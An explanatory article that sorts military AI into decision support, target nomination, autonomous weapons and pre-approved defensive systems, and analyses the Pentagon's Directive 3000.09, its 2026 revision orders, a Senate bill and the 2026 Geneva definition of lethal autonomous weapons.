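# How military AI is classified: decision support, target nomination, autonomous weapons and pre-approved defensive systems

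## The four roles and the questions that separate them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) at many points between taking a picture and firing a weapon. Some software sorts intelligence for analysts, some proposes targets, and some controls weapons that find and strike targets after a person switches them on. Governments, lawyers and software suppliers disagree about which of these uses to permit. Much of the disagreement is about classification, because a rule on autonomous weapons applies only to systems classified as autonomous weapons.

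The same image detector, with the same weaknesses, can serve in all four roles. The program processes a frame of drone video, draws a box round a vehicle and attaches a label and a confidence score. An analyst may see the box on a map and use it to count traffic on a road. A targeting staff may receive it as an entry on a list of things to strike. A munition in flight may steer into whatever the box encloses. A gun at the edge of a base may fire on the vehicle because commanders decided in advance that it should fire on any uncrewed vehicle approaching through a marked zone. Anyone classifying the system therefore has to look at what happens to the detector's output.

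### From objective to strike

US targeting doctrine is public and unusually detailed. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), issued by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for engagement or other action. A target in this sense is only a candidate, and people spend most of the targeting cycle deciding what to do with candidates.

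A commander first sets objectives and guidance that state the purpose of the operation, which targets take priority and what actions forces may take against them. Analysts then develop targets by studying an adversary system, such as an air defence network, and identifying which of its parts, such as radars and command posts, would matter if they stopped working. They nominate each object worth pursuing for development and open an electronic folder of intelligence, operational and legal information on it. Once the folder meets the required standard, the object joins a list of candidate targets.

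Outsiders often confuse the next two checks, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the object is what the analysts believe it is. In validation, a board or similar body asks whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when forces may use force). Validation is standard, but vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets that have a high risk of mischaracterisation or may have civilian as well as military uses, and an unfavourable answer from the agencies does not restrict the commander's authority to strike. The doctrine therefore does not require an independent intelligence review of every target, whether a machine or a person proposed it.

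Validated targets then go through a second nomination. The air, land and maritime components put forward the ones they want struck in a given period, and staff merge these requests into a single ranked list. Staff also work out which weapons would suit each target and how much collateral damage to expect. The commander approves, amends or rejects the list. Orders then assign aircraft and munitions to particular targets, and units plan the mission, confirm the target and attack. Assessment of the results informs the next round. The phases can overlap, and the Joint Chiefs describe the cycle as iterative.

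*Deliberate* targeting covers targets that staff can include in a plan, while *dynamic* targeting covers those that turn up too late for it, usually within the current 24 hours. Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The "target" step includes validation, legal and collateral-damage checks, the choice of weapon and approval. The same general standards of diligence apply, though the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail before the strike. If one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the first steps can be almost simultaneous and the route to approval much shorter.

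Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in how much time is available, and the U.S. Air Force, in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, warns against equating the first with fixed targets and the second with mobile ones. Staff can plan an attack on a mobile missile launcher for weeks and still have to hunt for it on the day. Dynamic targeting may also be more common in practice than the doctrine suggests. Retired US brigadier general Mark Odom, in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*, reports that in multiple exercises Army divisions uniformly dropped their deliberate plan on the day of execution and struck targets dynamically. In a deliberate process, weeks of work on a target folder may separate the image detector's flag from a strike, but the first step of the dynamic process produces a set of potential targets that people or sensors have detected and nominated for further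 development, so a flag and a nomination are nearly the same event.

### Four roles

To *select* a target, in the sense used from here on, is to determine which particular object or person a weapon will attack. To *engage* it is to apply force to it. With those two verbs the roles look like this:

| Role | What the software does | Place in the cycle | What people must still do before force follows |
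|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Informs a person's judgement without putting an object forward for attack | Any phase, from planning to assessment | Propose a target, approve it and order the attack |
| Target nomination | Puts a specific person or object forward as a candidate for attack | Target development and prioritisation; the "find" step when time is short | Review the candidate, approve it and order the attack |
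| Autonomous weapon system | Selects and engages targets once a person has activated it | Execution | Nothing after activation |
| Pre-approved defensive autonomy | Fires on incoming threats within limits that commanders set beforehand | Execution, in defence | Nothing, as long as the threat falls inside the limits |

The four roles are an analytical scheme. No official text divides the field this way, and specialists draw the lines elsewhere. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) use two categories in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They treat target nomination as one function of decision support, alongside describing a situation and predicting how it will develop. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) also place nomination under decision support,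 but they give it its own heading, separate from intelligence processing, because its outputs so directly affect who or what forces attack.

Official definitions mostly cover the weapon systems in the table. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons defines several kinds of weapon system, and the United Nations talks in Geneva have concentrated on lethal autonomous weapons. According to SIPRI, the wider international discussion began to include targeting, planning and intelligence analysis only in 2023. *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024), an essay on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, explains that decision support is not a formal topic of the UN debate on autonomous weapons because, in theory, humans still make the targeting decisions.

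The bottom two rows of the table overlap. US policy treats a defensive gun that fires by itself as a kind of autonomous weapon, which fits the definitions above because the gun selects and engages targets. It has its own row here because commanders make the human judgement unusually early, hours or months before the gun fires, and about a class of threats. Anyone examining that judgement has to look at the limits they approved. Any such scheme is likely to have borderline cases. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, note that there is no universally accepted standard for deciding whether a given artefact is a fully autonomous weapon, and that the literature generally treats autonomy as a spectrum.

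### The tests, in order

Five questions sort a system into these roles.

1. What is the output?
2. Who determines the particular target?
3. Does force follow without a further human act?
4. What limits did people approve beforehand, and which people?
5. Does a person have the time and the information to refuse?

The first question is whether the system's output singles out a particular person or object to attack. It comes first because output is the easiest thing to observe. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a system that combines data from many sensors into one picture of the battlefield for commanders. It is decision support because it recommends nothing. They concede that the picture still influences what commanders decide, but so does all the other information commanders receive, so influence alone can't distinguish decision support from target nomination. Rankings are harder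 to classify. Blanchard and Bruun point out that software which prioritises targets affects which ones its users see at all. If people whose job is to strike threats receive a list of vehicles sorted by "threat", the list works as a set of target nominations, whatever it is called.

Improving a system's accuracy does not change whether it is an intelligence tool or a nomination tool. Wood and colleagues observe that the two can make exactly the same mistakes, with the same severity, and that the scale of the problem differs only because of the significance of the output. For example, a detector that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier produces a wrong traffic count when used for intelligence, but puts the bus on a strike list when used for target nomination.

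Who determines the particular target is harder to answer, because people can choose at several levels of detail. "Tanks" is a class, "the tanks in that wood" is a group, and "that tank" is a particular target. Blanchard and Bruun describe autonomous weapons as carrying out general decisions that people made in advance, for instance about types of target, and applying them to particular targets during the attack. How much the weapon chooses depends on its surroundings as well as its instructions. A weapon sent to attack tanks has little to choose in a small area that holds one column of them, but a great deal if it searches a wide area for hours with the same instructions. Wood and colleagues mention long-range anti-ship missiles that can pick out specific ships within a group of surface vessels. People choose the group and the missile chooses the ship, so whether this counts as human selection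 depends on the definition in use. The Pentagon's directive counts a weapon as *semi-autonomous* if it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person.

The question that separates target nomination from the two weapon roles is whether force follows without a further human act. If the person at the console does nothing, a nominated candidate stays on the list, whereas an autonomous weapon, even a closely supervised one, goes ahead with the attack. The option to override is a real safeguard, but a supervisor who merely watches has performed no further act, because the weapon does not need the supervisor's input to attack.

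The consequences of an error differ accordingly. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, Blanchard and Bruun write, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. The same misidentification by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Retired lieutenant general David Deptula, the principal attack planner for the coalition air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, draws roughly the same line in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. He distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain (the process of identifying and striking targets) from AI that controls it. This distinction works well for the two ends of the range but is less useful for a system whose proposals people nearly always accept.

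Limits set in advance distinguish a defensive gun from a weapon that roams. Blanchard and Bruun list the usual limits as types of target, duration of operation and geographical range. Together with the operating mode, these form an *engagement envelope*, the approved bounds on what a system may attack, where and when. Any responsible use of an autonomous weapon involves some envelope, so a system belongs in the defensive row only if its limits confine it to threats that are already on their way. It also matters who approved the limits. A commander who draws a zone on a map is clearly answerable for it, but engineers make some targeting decisions much earlier, during design and development, when they settle the *target profile*, the sensor characteristics that the system matches against before it treats something as a target. For example, an engineer who decides how fast an object must move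 to count as a missile makes a small part of a targeting decision, perhaps years before anyone fires.

The last question applies wherever a person nominally decides or supervises. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that a human who authorises a strike is not necessarily able to assess whether it is lawful. If the software supplies a target profile but little of the context behind it, the reviewer has almost nothing to base that assessment on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, makes this worse, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that it can turn the human into a passive approver. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) goes further, arguing from the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023 that software involved in identifying, selecting and nominating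 targets may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, wrote that in the recent operations against Iran US forces had relied on AI in sending more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes. This rate does not show how long anyone had to decide, because many people can review targets in parallel and staff may have validated some of these long before the operation began. Assessing the human review would require knowing how much time each reviewer had and what each reviewer saw.

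If a target nomination system fails this test because its reviewers approve everything within seconds, it is clearer to keep calling it target nomination and to state separately that the review is a formality. The strike still needs a person to act, and that person can be ordered to slow down and is responsible for the approval. Reclassifying the system as an autonomous weapon would blur that difference. The argument for doing so has some merit, since the software arguably now determines who dies, and it is the best reason for asking the question at all.

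### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses three shorthand terms. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot apply force until a person acts. A human is *on the loop* when the system will apply force unless a person stops it. A human is *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene between activation and attack. These terms correspond to the question about a further human act, and they are useful as long as they are read as describing only that.

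Labels such as "human in the loop" describe an arrangement of people, machines, communications and orders, so nobody can determine which one applies by reading the image detector's source code. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target and the operator engages it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently. Switching modes therefore changes the operator's place in the loop, and radio jamming can too. Wood and colleagues describe modules that Ukrainian firms sell for drones so that an attack can continue after the link to the pilot fails. With such a module, a pilot may begin a flight in the loop and end it out of the loop. The label must also specify which decision it covers, because an officer who approves a missile launch is in the loop for the launch but may be out of it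 when the missile picks a ship.

The labels also don't measure how well anyone is supervising. An operator is on the loop whether watching one gun or 20. Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN expert group in Geneva has moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which at least takes into account what the circumstances require of the person.

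### Capability and authorised use

The four roles depend on both what a system can do and what people have permitted it to do. *Capability* depends on the hardware and software, including whether the software has any connection to a weapon. *Authorised use* depends on the mode commanders have approved, the rules of engagement, and who must consent to what. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the same system may function as decision support or as an autonomous weapon, depending on its configuration, rules of engagement and operational command, and that policymakers may need to distinguish the two case by case.

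Orders can limit a system to less than it is capable of, as when a crew keeps an automatic gun in manual mode, but they cannot give it capabilities it lacks. An order cannot turn a detector with no connection to a weapon into an autonomous weapon. An engineer who connects the detector's output to a fire-control computer, however, may make it part of one without changing the detector's code.

Capability, authorised use and actual use also require different evidence. A manufacturer's brochure can support a claim about capability, though it may exaggerate. Authorised use is set out in orders, directives and contracts, many of them secret. What crews actually do may differ from both. Wood and colleagues, whose taxonomy classifies systems rather than particular deployments, acknowledge that the system alone rarely determines whether its use is permissible and that context usually matters far more.

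## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

The United States was the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 as Directive 3000.09 and reissued it in January 2023. The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to the department's own offices, services and commands, but not to the CIA or any other agency. Its main practical purpose is to identify which proposed weapons need approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials before anyone develops or fields them. It therefore sorts weapons into kinds, and outsiders can use its definitions as a working rule for classification.

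### Three kinds of weapon system

The directive defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". The type of software doesn't matter. Gregory Allen pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Washington research institute CSIS, that the definition does not mention machine learning and that traditional software is enough for some autonomous weapons. Autonomy in flight doesn't count either, so a hypersonic missile that calculates its own best trajectory towards a target people chose is no more autonomous under this definition than one on a fixed path.

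*Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems* are autonomous weapon systems designed to let operators step in and end an engagement, including when the weapon malfunctions, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". They still count as autonomous because they fire unless somebody stops them. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic call supervised defensive systems semi-autonomous in their 2023 review of the directive, but the directive classifies them as autonomous.

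A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer the munition in its last seconds. The operator must still decide what to attack, so an image detector in such a weapon may draw boxes around potential targets but may not select one to attack.

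The directive's two editions define target selection differently, and the older wording is clearer. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined it as determining that a target "is to be engaged". The 2023 edition defines it as identifying a target "for engagement". Taken literally, the newer wording could cover software that picks out a possible target and leaves someone else to decide whether to engage it. That can't be the intention, since the same glossary allows semi-autonomous weapons to identify "potential targets".

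The semi-autonomous category is also broad enough to include homing missiles that look for their target only after launch. Such a missile flies to an area, switches on its seeker and homes in on what it finds. The directive treats it as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A missile fired at a lone warship on the open sea therefore qualifies partly because the sea around the ship is empty, while the same missile fired into a crowded strait fits the definition much less clearly.

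The word "intended" broadens the category further. In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Noah Tan discusses the American firm Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups. The firm has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each attack. Tan concludes that a weapon with features of an autonomous system is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one.

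### What falls outside

The directive does not apply to:

- cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms, however autonomous
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator steers manually, such as wire-guided missiles
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Some of these exclusions follow from the directive's subject, since an unguided bomb doesn't select targets. Others, such as those for mines and cyber capabilities, are choices. A mine goes off with no operator present, so without the exclusion officials would have to argue about whether it selects its victims. Cyber capabilities can be as autonomous as any missile, but the directive excludes them entirely.

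The 2023 list adds an exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems, which is probably the most important exclusion for AI. It is the basis for arguing that the directive does not cover software that only recommends targets. The exclusion's scope depends on the definition of "weapon system", which the directive takes from the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms. The directive clearly covers an image detector in a munition's guidance section, but not the same detector when it feeds an analyst's map.

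An unarmed platform can also cross the boundary if it is later fitted with weapons. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. His *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) notes that the directive's 2023 edition applies expressly to "armed platforms" and so leaves out a surveillance drone that carries no weapons. This matters in practice because critics have complained that early armed drones avoided proper review by entering service unarmed.

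### Working through the flow chart

Senior review requires approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both points. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Formal development starts only after the early work to mature the technology. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, according to Breaking Defense. Laboratory work and field experiments can therefore advance considerably before anyone has to request a review.

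The directive includes a flow chart for deciding which weapons need one. It comes down to four questions about a proposed weapon:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or is it only for semi-autonomous use?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that targets equipment, for defending installations or platforms with people on them against time-critical or saturation attack?
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that targets equipment, for defending remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
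4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, to equipment?

If the answer to any of the four questions is "yes", the weapon goes through the Pentagon's ordinary acquisition process. Otherwise it goes to senior review, and the Pentagon may not develop or field it if the reviewers refuse.

Suppose a company puts the image detector into a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. In the first version, an operator marks a vehicle on a screen and the drone dives onto it. This version is semi-autonomous, so the answer to question 1 is yes. The company then adds a second mode, in which the drone attacks any vehicle that matches a stored profile. Since 2023 the semi-autonomous exemption has covered only weapons with no mode intended to work autonomously, so the answer to question 1 is now no. The other three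 answers are also no, because the drone is used for attack rather than defense and carries an explosive. The drone therefore needs senior review, even if commanders expect to use the second mode rarely.

At the first review, officials verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, limits each engagement to a period and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check safeguards against failure and tampering, the test plans, consistency with the Pentagon's AI principles and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, developers must have demonstrated most of this in realistic tests, and lawyers must have completed the full legal review. Weapons exempt from senior review still need testing and a legal review, and must still meet the design requirement on human judgment. Programme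 offices must also document that an exemption applies. Scharre describes this as creating a box to tick, so that no weapon avoids review because nobody considered whether it needed one.

Approval covers a particular use of a weapon as well as the weapon itself. The 2023 edition requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved, but it sets no threshold for a substantial difference. Only the first of these concerns the software, so a weapon approved for attacking radars in open desert could need a new review before use against trucks in a town, even if its code hasn't changed. In 2022, Allen had pointed out that developers retrain machine-learning models so often that restarting the review each time would make the process impossible. He suggested that reviewers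 approve the procedure for updates and specify which new features would require another review.

Commanders also need specific approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. A gun that is exempt because it protects a base would lose the exemption if a unit mounted it on a lorry and drove it forward to attack.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials requests a waiver. The 2012 edition excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 edition omits this exclusion, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of these weapons.

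### The exemptions for defence

Questions 2 and 3 of the flow chart are the nearest official equivalent to the category of pre-approved defensive autonomy. Weapons of this kind include ship and base defences such as Phalanx, a gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself. The directive does not define time-critical or saturation attacks. In ordinary usage, a time-critical attack leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot, and a saturation attack brings more threats at once than a crew can handle.

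| Exempt use | Must an operator supervise? | Permitted targets | Only against time-critical or saturation attack? | Position in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending installations with people in them | Yes | Equipment | Yes | Exempt, without the extension to networked defence |
| Defending platforms with people aboard | Yes | Equipment | Yes | Exempt for onboard defence only |
| Defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Yes | Equipment | No | Not exempt |
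| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force | No | Equipment | No | Exempt |

The directive exempts defensive systems from senior review only if they target equipment. In the 2012 edition, the exemption applied to targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 edition instead uses "materiel targets", the military's term for equipment, and Scharre considers the substance unchanged. An autonomous weapon designed to attack people is not exempt under either edition, so it has to go to senior review, where officials could approve it. The common belief that the Pentagon forbids such weapons comes from mistaking this condition for a ban. The exemption also covers targeting equipment with people inside, so a defensive system may select an aircraft with a pilot in it.

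One of the two ways the 2023 edition widened the exemptions was by adding *networked* defence, in which the weapon can be somewhere other than the place it protects. Scharre explains that the old requirement to keep the two together gave people physical access to the weapon, so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Breaking Defense concluded that if the network fails and nobody is on site, the weapon may still fire. That seems right on the wording, because a weapon counts as operator-supervised if it is designed to let operators intervene. A broken link does not change the design, though it does remove the safeguard that justified the exemption.

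The other addition covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The 2012 text required senior approval to put a supervised defensive system on an uncrewed ship, but the new text does not. Scharre also noticed that the new exemption omits the wording about local defence and time-critical or saturation attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depends heavily on the word "defending". He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for self-defence. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval as long as it did not target people, though he noted that tanks usually have people in them.

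The text allows Kallenborn's example, though only on a stretched reading. An operator would still have to supervise the robot dog, and its engagements would have to stay within limits of time and area, but nothing requires an attack to be under way before it fires. This exemption is therefore wider than the usual idea of a defensive system, which is a gun that shoots at things already flying towards it.

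### Human judgment and the missing loop

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people, including senior officers, have believed that it does. Neither edition contains the phrase. Semi-autonomous weapons keep a person in the loop by definition, but the Pentagon may also build autonomous weapons if they pass the review or fall under an exemption. In one example Allen collected, from February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point". Allen wrote that Pelini was "simply wrong". The error mattered especially in Pelini's job, because the directive expressly exempts some of the defences his office might have wanted. Two months after Pelini's remark, General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, gave a similar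 account of policy on lethal force against people.

The directive requires designers to enable commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it never defines "appropriate". Tan reports that the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. This reasoning is sound. Requiring a person to approve every shot would disable a ship's defences against a volley of missiles, but a rule loose enough for the ship would be too loose for a drone hunting vehicles in a town. The drawback is that nobody can tell from the directive whether a particular arrangement falls short.

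The directive's other provisions suggest what would count as human judgment. They mention commanders as well as operators, so the judgment need not come from the person at the console. Reviewers examine whether it can take place in "the envisioned planning and employment processes", which implies that a decision about where and when to launch may be enough. The weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with human intentions, or else stop or obtain further instructions from an operator. The 2023 version added the limit on area. Scharre takes this to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that the 2023 version loosened the standard for testing, which once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

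Milder versions of the misreading persist. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe the directive as requiring human oversight in the use of autonomous weapons. This is true in that trained operators must be able to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions, but it could mislead readers into picturing somebody watching each engagement. Tan thinks a natural reading is that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, though he adds that the Pentagon has never directly said so. The directive's text supports only the narrower claim that such a weapon first needs senior approval or a waiver.

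### The tanks that scatter

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group". The directive defines this as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a specific type, such as one model of tank.

Tan tests the definition with a case. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to strike it. People selected the formation as a specific target group, so the attack begins as semi-autonomous. But by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have broken formation to seek cover. The question is whether the drones may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

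Tan thinks the answer is uncertain, even if the drones search only the area where the brigade sent them. He says the search would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original selection. If the drones then attacked unlawfully, it would also be unclear whether the commander who approved the target was responsible, or on what basis. He wants the Pentagon to expand the definition to deal with such cases.

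The classification depends largely on how the drones recognise the tanks. If a sensor had tracked each vehicle continuously since the operator selected the group, the drones would be attacking the same tanks even after they dispersed, and the operator's selection would still determine the targets. But Tan's drones have only a description of a tank and an area to search, so a tank from another unit that drove through would match just as well. In effect, they are searching for a type of target, which the definition excludes. Limiting the search to one area doesn't make them fit the definition, because autonomous weapons must have geographic limits too.

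On the better reading, the swarm becomes an autonomous weapon when it starts to search. The best counterargument comes from the provision on homing missiles. If crews may rely on tactics to make it likely that a seeker finds only the chosen targets, a brigade could argue that the only tanks in the area were the ones it had selected. That argument may be persuasive for a small valley a minute after the sighting, but it is much weaker here because 20 minutes pass before the drones take off. By then, tanks moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where they started, an area of more than 300 square kilometres.

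Somebody has to decide during development what the drones do when the formation is gone, so that the decision doesn't fall to the brigade in the middle of an attack. If the drones turn back or prompt an operator to choose again, the system stays semi-autonomous. If they are meant to search and strike on their own, the system has an autonomous mode and needs senior review before formal development begins.

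### Critics and defenders

Human Rights Watch's main objection is that the directive prohibits nothing. The organisation wants bans on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people. Under the directive, either kind could go ahead with senior approval or a waiver. The Pentagon does not dispute this. Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The two sides disagree over whether a demanding procedure is an adequate substitute for a ban.

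There is little evidence about the procedure. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. Allen gave a similar account in 2022 and argued that perhaps the strongest proof of the review's rigour was that no part of the department had even tried to pass it. Breaking Defense raised two other possibilities, that no programme had the characteristics that trigger a review or that any that did had received a waiver. Programmes may also have stayed in the experimental phase, where the requirement does not apply. Any of these would explain the absence of reviews. When campaigners raised the matter in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons, so even the number of reviews is now uncertain. Human Rights Watch's call for transparency is its most practical demand, because without transparency outsiders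 cannot judge whether the review restrains anything.

It fairly criticizes both editions for not making clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who determines it. Less convincingly, it objects that the 2023 edition deletes several references to "control", a word the United States has resisted in international talks. An official answered that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment, and that it was cleaner to concentrate on judgment. The 2023 edition still uses the word in one important requirement, that the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon retain "control" over the choice of targets.

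Another complaint concerns the definition of "unintended engagement", the kind of accident the directive exists to prevent. The 2012 definition referred to force "resulting in damage to" unintended targets, and the new one refers to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the new wording leaves out harm to civilians near a legitimate target. The official reply was that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The fear seems overstated, because both definitions also include unacceptable levels of collateral damage, a clause that Human Rights Watch omits from its quotation.

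Officials mostly defended the update as modest. Horowitz spoke of "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and attributed the timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks argued that the update would help keep the country a leader in safety as well as in deploying new systems (Edwards, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive*). Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure signaled to project managers that they could proceed, because they now knew which criteria they had to satisfy. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots made the same observation as a criticism, saying, "It's not a policy of self-restraint."

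### Orders to rewrite it

President Donald Trump ordered a further update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to issue it and required annual reviews afterwards. The memorandum does not specify any change to the definitions, the exemptions or the senior review, and it does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The new text must ensure that the department adopts AI systems deliberately and that those systems respect the chain of command. It must also fit a general policy that calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable and controllable. The policy defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a person supervising an autonomous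 weapon could meet that definition without approving any shot.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, and as of 4 December 2026 there was no public sign of a reissued directive. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials meanwhile aimed to have a new command for uncrewed forces in initial operation by October 2027. The article did not mention a new directive. The department may have completed a revision without publishing it, but until a new edition is public, outsiders can apply only the 2023 one.

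Congress may limit what a revision can change. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill with its own rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and keep the requirement for appropriate human judgment. As part of that requirement, systems would have to let human operators supervise them, intervene, end an engagement and take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also prohibit the use of autonomy or AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not in choosing nuclear targets.

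The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It assigned much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The bill went to the full Senate on an 18–9 vote. In early October, Congress had still not settled the final version, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

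O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Senator Mark Kelly's amendment, the source of some of this language, would override the president's memorandum by barring the removal of humans from the chain of decisions that leads to a strike. A statute would bind the Pentagon in a way that its own directive does not. But as the Arms Control Association describes the provisions, they would require only that a person be able to supervise and intervene, so a weapon that fires unless its operator stops it would still be lawful. The directive already makes such supervision a condition of its defensive exemptions, and the bill would extend it to autonomous weapons generally.

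## The definition agreed in Geneva in 2026

The Pentagon's directive applies only to the Pentagon, and the closest thing to an international definition comes from Geneva. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2017 they replaced these informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The group decides by consensus, so any of the treaty's 128 member states can block a text. In 2023 those states asked it to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

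The group finished the task at the last session of its mandate. The official date is Friday 4 September 2026, but that day the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recommended that delegates stop the clock. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), an account by a participant from the South Korean organisation Peacemomo, reports that closed talks went on until 3 a.m. on Saturday.

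Paragraph 25 of the group's final report contains the definition. Diplomats call it a "characterization" to signal that it is a working description they may revise. Aurel Sari quotes and analyses its opening sentence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The wording differs in several places from the group's December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025).

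| Element | December 2025 draft | Adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system consists of | "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
| What it can do | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
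| Lethality | Only in the name, "lethal autonomous weapon system" | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| The human's part | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |
| Human choices made beforehand | Setting the parameters of a target does not take a system out of the definition | Setting a class of targets still does not, but choosing the specific target or group does |

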